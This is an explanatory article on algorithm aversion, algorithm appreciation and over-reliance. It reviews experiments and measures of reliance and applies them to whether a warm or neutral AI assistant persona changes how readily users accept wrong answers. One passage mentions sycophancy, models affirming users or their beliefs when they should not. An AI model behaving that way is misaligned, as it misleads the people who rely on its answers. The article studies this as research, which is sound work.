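# Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and the design of AI personas

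## What are algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and automation bias?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight, or to choose it less often, because it comes from an algorithm and not from a person. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Both terms come from psychological research on forecasts and numerical estimates. They are now relevant to the design of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers can choose how friendly the assistant sounds. If a friendly manner makes people accept answers too easily, a cooler one might make them more careful, or it might lead them to treat the assistant as an impartial machine and defer to it just as much.

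Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which animals, apart from primates, were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the assistant gives a plausible wrong one, Asian elephants. One version of the assistant might add a greeting, a compliment on the question and an offer of more facts about elephants, while another might give only the two-word answer. Which user is more likely to believe it? In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used this question in an experiment, sometimes with this wrong answer, and assigned each person to either a warm chatbot or a neutral one.

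Both users know that they are dealing with a machine. Neither is comparing a person's judgment with a computer's, so any difference between them is not, strictly speaking, algorithm aversion or appreciation, and it is important not to call it either.

### Preferring a source and being wrong to accept it

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term for a common tendency among people who need a forecast. They often choose a human forecaster over a statistical formula that forecasts better, especially after seeing the formula make mistakes. The paper uses "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. The algorithm produced numbers, and people could not talk to it. People were suspicious of such formulas long before the term existed. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and reported that formulas did better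 than human judges, but the experts concerned were sceptical.

The term "algorithm appreciation" came four years after "algorithm aversion". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people moved further towards identical numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They also noted that other researchers had often miscited Dietvorst and colleagues as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Dietvorst and colleagues had shown only that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, and participants who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human. So the two terms do not describe separate groups of people, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both attitudes as dependent on context.

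That paper also defines aversion more narrowly, as resistance to algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgment. Aversion in this sense is always a mistake, but under the wider definition it may not be. Someone who discounts a poor algorithm merely because it is an algorithm counts as averse under the wider definition but loses nothing by discounting it.

To say whether people are making a mistake, we need terms that take the quality of the advice into account. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. These terms describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A user in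 a hurry may accept an answer she does not much trust, and a user who trusts the assistant may still look the answer up. Ibrahim and colleagues extend over-reliance to include handing over decisions that a person ought to keep. Over-reliance in the narrower sense of accepting a wrong answer is easier to observe, but still takes some care to measure.

Over-reliance and algorithm appreciation can each occur without the other. The user who believes in the elephants has over-relied on the assistant, but if she would have believed a librarian who told her the same thing, she has not shown algorithm appreciation. A person who gives an accurate formula more weight than a stranger's guess shows appreciation and benefits from it. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, appreciation becomes a problem when it is unreflective and people defer to an algorithm against their own better judgment or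 knowledge of the case.

Automation bias is an older idea, from research on cockpits and other settings where people work beside automatic monitors. It means letting an automated system's output replace one's own checks. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which includes the phrase "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In her simulated flights, participants had gauges they knew to be accurate and an automated aid they knew to be fallible. Pressing a button because the aid recommended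 it, when the gauges showed otherwise, was a commission error. Overlooking a gauge in the red zone because the aid gave no prompt was an omission error.

A chatbot can lead people to make both commission and omission errors. Accepting the elephants without a search is a commission error and a case of over-reliance. If an assistant leaves the penalty clause out of a contract summary and the reader signs without noticing, that is an omission error. Defining over-reliance as accepting wrong advice excludes this error, since every sentence in the summary may have been true. Most experiments on chatbot style count the wrong answers people accept, so they will not detect it either.

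### Warmth and competence

An assistant's persona is the consistent manner and character it presents to users. Its warmth is how friendly and well-intentioned its words seem. Its perceived competence is how capable users think it is, regardless of its actual accuracy.

The terms warmth and competence come from the stereotype content model in social psychology. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, proposed that stereotypes of social groups vary mainly along these two dimensions, and that many groups score high on one and low on the other. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, extends this to how people judge anyone they meet. Warmth covers a person's perceived intentions, and competence covers their perceived ability to act on them. People judge warmth sooner and give it more weight. The two judgments also affect each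 other. In Solomon Asch's 1946 studies, an intelligent person came across as wise if described as warm and as sly if described as cold.

People seem to judge software in much the same way. In nine studies with 3,300 participants, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, found that people perceived both qualities in real AI systems, including virtual assistants and game-playing programs. Participants saw a system as warmer when its goals matched human interests, and as more competent when it ran without human direction. Neither factor depends on tone, so a designer who deletes every compliment and exclamation mark makes the wording less warm but may remove only part of the warmth that users perceive.

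The theory does not settle whether a colder manner will make an assistant seem more or less competent. Fiske and colleagues report that when people judge an individual, perceived warmth and competence tend to rise together, though modestly, in a halo effect. When people judge groups, the two often move in opposite directions. For example, people in every country studied saw the rich as smart but not nice. If users judge an assistant as they would an individual, a colder manner should make it seem somewhat less competent. If they judge it as a machine, and so as part of a group they already think of as cold and capable, the colder manner could make it seem more competent.

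### Four meanings of "machine-like"

The word "machine-like" can refer to at least four separate things, and an experiment on one of them is not automatically evidence about another.

The *source label* is what people are told about who or what produced the advice. Logg and colleagues varied almost nothing except this label. In one of their experiments, everyone guessed the weight of a person in a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had computed it, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both statements were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

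The *description of the system* says what kind of thing it is, and doesn't require pretending that a person wrote the answers. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues made short videos that presented large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism, its purpose and its supposed intentions. A description can also be a single phrase. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) used metaphors chosen for their place in the stereotype content model, including "shrewd travel executive" (competent and cold) and "toddler" (warm and not competent).

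In practice, a source label nearly always comes with some description of the source. Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, told participants that their statistical model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts". Such details may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which the framing of the human and algorithmic advisers changed how competent each seemed, and so whether people showed aversion or appreciation.

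*Response style* is how the advice is phrased, and it is what separates the two elephant answers. Style varies in more than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues list features of language models that may encourage over-reliance. These include human touches, such as follow-up questions and expressions of empathy, and imitation of experts through citations, orderly structure, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. If an editor removed all the empathy but kept the marks of expertise, the result would look neutral but still encourage belief.

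Finally, there is the *model's own behaviour*, meaning how often it is wrong and how often it affirms users or their beliefs when it should not, which researchers call sycophancy. Yazan and colleagues held accuracy fixed by giving every participant three correct and three incorrect answers, whichever chatbot they had. But when a company trains a model to be warmer, the training may change its answers as well as its manner, and users could then accept more wrong answers simply because they receive more of them.

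The classic studies of aversion and appreciation compared sources of advice. Logg and colleagues changed the label on identical advice. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had seen the formula or the human forecaster perform, then had them choose between the two. In both cases the advice was a number, so its style could not vary. People who design personas mostly control response style and, through training, the model's behaviour. They also influence how the AI is described, as do advertisers and journalists, but the label hardly varies because users of an AI assistant generally know that it is one. Using the classic experiments as evidence about personas requires assuming that a terse, impersonal answer affects readers in the same way as a stronger "algorithm" label would. This is possible but needs testing.

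Even if the assumption holds, the effect could go in either direction. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people tend to prefer AI where they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. An impersonal style might increase reliance by making an assistant seem more capable, but it might equally reduce reliance by making the assistant seem less able to take account of the person asking. Which effect is stronger could well differ between a tax calculation and a question about a marriage.

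### What a cooler assistant might do

There are two main views of what happens when designers make an AI less warm. The simpler one is that people over-rely on it less. On this view, friendliness makes people less careful, so without it they check more and accept fewer wrong answers. *From tools to thieves* (2025) offers some support for the premise, citing earlier work in which people relied more on AI they perceived as warm.

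The other view, which can be called the displacement claim, is that removing warmth only shifts over-reliance into deference to a seemingly objective machine. Its proponents can accept that warmth encourages reliance, but they hold that a flat, impersonal manner does too, because it suggests that the answer comes from calculation and that nobody is trying to please. A user who would have believed a friendly assistant because it seemed to be on her side would therefore still believe an impersonal one, because it seems neutral.

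Suppose, for illustration, that users accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from a warm assistant. On the simpler view, they should accept noticeably fewer, perhaps 30, from a neutral assistant with the same error rate. On the displacement claim, they should still accept about 40. A stronger form of the claim, that apparent objectivity persuades people more than warmth does, predicts more than 40. A result of 35 would fit a mixed account, in which removing warmth helps but deference to the machine cancels part of the benefit.

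A figure that stays at 40 would not establish displacement, because the same result would appear if style made no difference to anyone. Displacement means that one source of reliance has replaced another, so establishing it also requires evidence that users rate the neutral assistant as more competent or more objective, and that those ratings go along with accepting its errors. Displacement is more plausible if the neutral version adopts the clipped tone of a laboratory report than if it only leaves out a compliment.

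A drop to 30 would also need a closer look. If users of the cooler assistant also rejected more of its correct answers, they would have become warier of everything it told them, and some of the over-reliance would have turned into under-reliance. A fall in the number of wrong answers accepted would show that people had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones only if there were no matching fall in the number of correct answers accepted.

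## How is over-reliance measured?

To compare how many wrong answers people accept from a warm assistant and a neutral one, an experiment has to count them, but many of the best-known experiments measured something else. Some recorded how far people shifted a numerical estimate towards the advice. Others recorded which adviser people chose, whether they checked an answer, or how much they said they trusted the system. The same users can appear more or less careful depending on the measure.

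### The judge-advisor task

Logg and colleagues' experiments on algorithm appreciation used a procedure called the judge-advisor task, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate. She then sees an estimate from an adviser, which may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and gives a final answer. Researchers usually summarise the result as the weight of advice:

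weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that the person in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 pounds and changes her answer to 151. She has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had kept her first guess and 1 if she had adopted the advice. The first guess is essential because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final answer close to the advice may come from someone who changed her mind a great deal or from someone who was already close to it.

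People usually move less than halfway towards an adviser's estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions and 48% towards those who sounded expert. Moving about halfway would often be wiser, since the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than one alone. Of the characteristics tested, only what people had heard about the adviser's quality independently predicted how far they moved overall. This makes it plausible that an assistant's perceived competence affects reliance, but the meta-analysis compared descriptions of advisers, not differences in tone.

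The formula can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate, and it divides by zero when the two are equal. Someone who guesses 162 pounds, sees advice of 163 and ends on 165 has a weight of advice of 3. Moving away from the advice produces a negative weight. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) followed Logg and colleagues in setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, whereas *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) allowed values up to 5, to keep participants whose final answers were more confident than the advice.

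Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. Their average weight is 0.3, the same as that of someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice. With a chatbot's factual answers, people can only adopt the advice completely or ignore it, because there is no answer partway between "dolphins" and "elephants". A high weight of advice is also not over-reliance if the advice was good.

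### Choices, agreement, checking and trust

Dietvorst and colleagues used a simpler measure, the choice between advisers, but Love and colleagues note that it does not distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. If people would give a formula's advice a weight of 0.42 and a person's advice a weight of 0.40, nearly all of them might pick the formula when forced to choose. Measuring their choices would then suggest strong appreciation, while measuring the weights would suggest almost none. Neither measure would show whether these people accept the formula's mistakes.

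To measure over-reliance, researchers need to supply answers they know to be right or wrong, assign them at random and count how many people accept each kind. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot experiment did this. But agreement does not always show reliance, because a user who already held the same belief would agree with the assistant without relying on it. *Knowing About Knowing* therefore reports both an agreement fraction (how often people's answers match the advice) and a switch fraction (how often people adopt the advice after first disagreeing with it).

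The switch fraction requires a first answer, and asking for one changes the situation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions do not include one. Someone who asks a chatbot about animals and mirrors, for example, probably has no answer of her own. Comparing two personas does not require a first answer. If researchers assign the personas at random, each group should contain about as many people who already believed the claim about elephants, so any reliable difference in agreement should come from the persona.

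These experiments also contain far more errors than a good assistant makes, and this problem is harder to fix. Yazan and colleagues made half the answers wrong, as did Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but participants who notice that many answers are wrong may become warier than they would be outside the experiment.

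Researchers can study how people check a chatbot's responses before settling on a final answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's responses and logged the clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting of 77 people who used it for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. Those who over-relied least read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. Those who over-relied most copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's text. Some of them hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error anyway. People who check more therefore don't necessarily catch more errors, particularly when they check by asking the same system again. Conversely, a user who never checks may happen to receive only right answers.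 Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little checking combined with heavy reliance may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look fine.

Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect, but they reflect behaviour least closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for only about 18% of the variation. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice that contradicted them, but average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

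Such scales are difficult to use for comparing personas. One of the four statements that Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind," which is close to a definition of perceived warmth. A friendlier assistant could score higher on this item, and so on the whole scale, even if people accepted no more of its answers.

### Willingness to accept and ability to tell right from wrong

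Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise, can show whether a persona has made people warier of every answer or better at spotting errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI by counting accepted right advice as a "hit" and accepted wrong advice as a "false alarm".

Imagine that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how plausible it is. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap because some wrong answers sound convincing. The user accepts any answer that seems plausible enough. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between right and wrong answers in average plausibility. Her *criterion*, written c, is how plausible an answer has to seem before she accepts it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, where H is the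 hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means she leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

A uniform change of tone seems more likely to affect the user's criterion than her sensitivity. If an assistant is equally curt about the dolphins and the elephants, its curtness doesn't help her tell which answer is wrong. It could still improve her sensitivity indirectly by prompting her to look things up.

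An invented example shows why the difference matters. An assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users who reject an answer work out their own, which is right 50% of the time when the assistant was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. The assistant has three personas, which give the same answers but affect users differently.

| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C |
|---|---|---|---|
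| Right answers accepted | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 47% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Final answers correct, assistant right on 80 of 100 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| Final answers correct, assistant right on 98 of 100 | 93.3 | 86.1 | 93.4 |

With persona A, users accept 72 of the 80 right answers and reject 8, of which they get 4 right on their own. They also reject 6 of the 20 wrong answers and get 1.8 of those right, for a total of 77.8 correct answers.

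Persona B reduces over-reliance but also lowers accuracy, so measuring over-reliance alone would make it look like a success. Users accept 9.4 wrong answers, down from 14, but they answer only about 1.4 of the extra questions correctly after rejecting the wrong answer. They also reject 12 more right answers and get 6 of those questions wrong. Accuracy falls by more than four and a half points, and users are no better than before at telling right answers from wrong. Only persona C improves that ability. Its users accept as many right answers as persona A's and fewer wrong ones.

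Users of personas A and B have the same sensitivity, although subtracting the percentage of wrong answers accepted from the percentage of right answers accepted makes B's users appear to discriminate better, with a gap of 28 points against 20 for A. In signal detection theory, the gap widens because the criterion moves towards the middle of the bell curve, where the curve is higher. This explanation assumes that impressions of plausibility follow bell curves of equal width. Experimenters can't observe this directly, so it is safest to report both acceptance rates alongside d′.

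With an assistant that is right on 98 of 100 questions, the case for persona B is much weaker. Per hundred questions, it prevents users from accepting about 0.5 wrong answers, but also about seven correct ones. A user who accepted every answer would get 98 right, more than with any of the personas, and would still get 80 right with the weaker assistant. Because these users do so badly on their own, rejecting an answer helps only if its chance of being right is below 37.5%.

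This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some may do more harm than others. Someone who accepts a wrong drug dose may take it, whereas someone who rejects an answer and is unsure of her own may hold off acting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. In the example, persona B is the better choice with the weaker assistant if accepting an assistant's error does more than about twice as much harm as making one's own. With the stronger assistant, accepting an error would have to do more than about 17 times as much harm.

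A study by Benk and Miller suggests that a design can shift people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without help, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present, but did not significantly change sensitivity (d′) or accuracy. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift in criterion. Because participants judged whether the theme was present, and not whether the advice was correct, the study is an analogy for accepting a chatbot's answers and not a direct test.

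Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to take any. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so under-reliance caused the larger loss of accuracy. These figures cover only cases of disagreement, which is partly why the acceptance rates are so much lower than in the three-persona example. Most participants also had their own answer to defend, so the results may not apply well to people who ask a chatbot because they have no answer.

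The method needs enough answers from each person. Z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, and many people will accept all or none of the wrong answers if they see only three, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the total. Someone who accepted all three then has a rate of 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With so few questions, the result for any one person is still very rough.

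### Measures of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance on AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show how people reached them. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance as such. Ten used a newer pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which cover both kinds of mistake but count only cases where the advice could have changed a person's answer for better or worse:

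- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of all those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people kept the right answer, out of all those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. For half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly (71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it). They concluded that the highlighting had reduced under-reliance and had not simply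 made people more compliant.

Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately makes it easier to see when people have only become more willing to follow advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so people took more good advice and more bad advice. A single combined score can miss this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more, with no detectable difference between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell them apart.

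Schemmer and colleagues' measures miss a kind of over-reliance that matters for research on chatbots. A user who first guesses magpies and then accepts the assistant's wrong answer, elephants, was wrong both times, so her case counts towards neither score. She has still over-relied on the assistant, probably in the most common way for people who ask about things they don't know. Raees and Papangelis show how much the terminology also varies. Schemmer and colleagues call a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "correct AI reliance", while another scheme's term for it is "beneficial over-reliance". Figures for over-reliance from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

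Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with their own first answer. Over-reliance means following it more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would. The researchers object to judging each acceptance by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, because following a reliable source can be sensible even though it sometimes means accepting an error.

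They then divide the shortfall in people's results into two parts. First they calculate the best score a rational person could achieve by choosing, case by case, between her own answer and the AI's. Then they calculate the best score for a rational person who must follow the AI as often as the participants did but can choose in which cases. The difference between these two scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

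Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish when to follow the AI from when not to. If the same holds for chatbots, a persona that only makes people less willing to accept answers in general would address the smaller problem.

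Schoeffer and colleagues later proposed a refinement that doesn't require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. They separate the quantity of reliance, meaning how often people follow the AI, from its quality, which is where their accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for that quantity. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who follow it half the time, at random, get 50% of decisions right. One change to the system makes them follow it only 30% of the time and another makes them follow it 90% of the time, and both raise accuracy to 60%. In the first case, people choose which advice to follow as well as possible and score 1 for quality. In the second, they choose as badly as possible and score 0, and accuracy rises only because they follow a fairly good AI more often. The calculation assumes yes-or-no decisions, in which rejecting a wrong answer gives the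 right one, whereas with more options people can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

All of these measures have problems when applied to conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's response may be partly right, that people may accept some sentences and reject others, and that its influence can build up over many turns. They suggest comparing users' drafts with their final versions and tracking how reliance changes during a session. For subjects with no agreed right answer, such as relationships or careers, they would ask whether users achieved what they wanted, which may take days or weeks to become clear.

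## When do people follow a machine's advice more than a person's?

People tend to follow a machine's advice more than a person's when they think the machine is better at the task, have not recently seen it make mistakes, and see no need for an adviser who understands them as individuals. When one of these conditions is not met, they often prefer a person, and sometimes end up worse off as a result. The best-known experiments can seem to contradict each other, partly because they differed in ways that have little to do with machines.

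### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues built each of their five experiments around a bet. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and forecast how past students had ranked among their classmates, using real application data such as test scores, work experience and the quality of an essay. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another made none but saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true answers. A third saw both their own results and the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

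The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. In the practice round, it still missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while participants missed by about 27. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

The same thing happened in two online experiments in which the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the human and the model results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

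In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among people who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. Many people had also expected too much of the model at first. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it managed six. Those who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15 from the model and only about nine from themselves, yet many bet on themselves anyway.

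In the last experiment, participants chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or on those of a stranger, who was an earlier participant. Seeing the model's results again made people less likely to choose it. Seeing the stranger's mistakes also lowered confidence in the stranger, from 3.11 to 2.79, only slightly less than the drop in confidence in the model, from 3.30 to 2.86. People still seemed to judge the model more harshly, since the stranger's errors were larger and seeing them did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the stranger. But the difference was smaller than the one between how people reacted to the model's mistakes and to their own.

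These participants learned the correct answer right after each forecast, which chatbot users rarely do. Someone who accepts Asian elephants as the answer to the mirror question may never find out that it was wrong, in which case the error won't discourage her from using the chatbot again.

### Giving an algorithm more weight

In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, the 202 participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The team then tried tasks where a preference for algorithms seemed less likely. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of ten songs, the figures were 37% for the algorithm and 21% for other people. When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date, the figures were 38% and 26%.

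Specialists did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, recruited mostly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

The advice in the photograph experiment was only a pound out, so people who moved further towards it became more accurate. People can also show algorithm appreciation and still rely on the algorithm too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants read that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the person's estimate and all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's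 estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so those advised by the algorithm moved further but also fell further short of the most accurate response.

The effect of the label in that experiment is also hard to interpret, because part of what looks like a liking for machines could be a sensible guess about quality. An algorithm that draws on 314 people is a better source than one stranger, and participants may have assumed something similar even where the description was only "an algorithm".

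Experts responded differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. One task was to estimate the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

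### Why the two findings are compatible

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is whether participants had seen how well the algorithm performed. Logg and colleagues never showed them this, and Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion only in the groups that had seen the model's results.

The studies also differed in what the algorithm was compared with. In most of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose between the model and their own judgment, so they may have rejected the model because they overrated themselves, not because they distrusted machines. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, using the airline task without the practice round. They found that 88% bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant, compared with 66% when it was their own estimate. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm,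 but people had more confidence in themselves than in a fellow participant. Comparing the algorithm with people's own estimates therefore weakened their preference for it but did not reverse it.

Studies also differ in how they measure preference. Making people choose one source outright, as Dietvorst and colleagues did, can exaggerate a preference but does not seem to create aversion. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose whether to hear from an algorithm or another participant, 39 chose the algorithm.

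Seeing the errors was the only one of these differences that turned a preference for the algorithm into a preference for a person. Neither team varied all three together, so how they combine is less certain. For example, seeing errors may matter much less to someone weighing advice than to someone who must accept or reject the adviser for ten rounds.

Later work suggests that people may not treat advisers the way they say they would. Logg and Schlund (2024) argue that studies conflict partly because some ask participants to imagine a decision and others have them make one. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict how they used it. Even if most people in a survey say they would rather ask a human, we can therefore infer little about what they will do with an answer already on the screen.

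### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even for romantic attraction. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found nearly the opposite for dating advice. They ran four laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. One experiment compared click rates on advertisements for advice from an algorithm and from a human. They report the results in *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary for marketers. The rates were similar for financial advice, at 1.6% for the algorithm and 1.8% for the human, but for dating advice they were 0.5% and 2.1%.

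Castelo and colleagues attribute the difference to how objective a task seems. They call a task objective if it depends on measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. People think machines are logical but lack feeling and intuition, so they expect machines to do badly at tasks where a human would rely on either.

How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. In another experiment, participants could use an algorithm to help them predict the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 after the first description and 0.22 after the second. But among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, reliance was about 0.4 under either description.

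A similar effect appeared outside the laboratory. People were more likely to click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice if it claimed that quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner, according to Boston University's research summary, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small average benefit of 0.23 on a standardised scale. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of presenting tasks as more objective.

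In the stock-index experiment, describing algorithms as more human increased reliance only where people doubted that a machine was suited to the task. They had little such doubt about the objective version. If an assistant's tone worked the same way, making it sound less human would reduce reliance on it for questions about feelings and change little for questions of fact. This is conjecture, because Castelo and colleagues changed what people read about algorithms in general, not how the algorithm addressed them.

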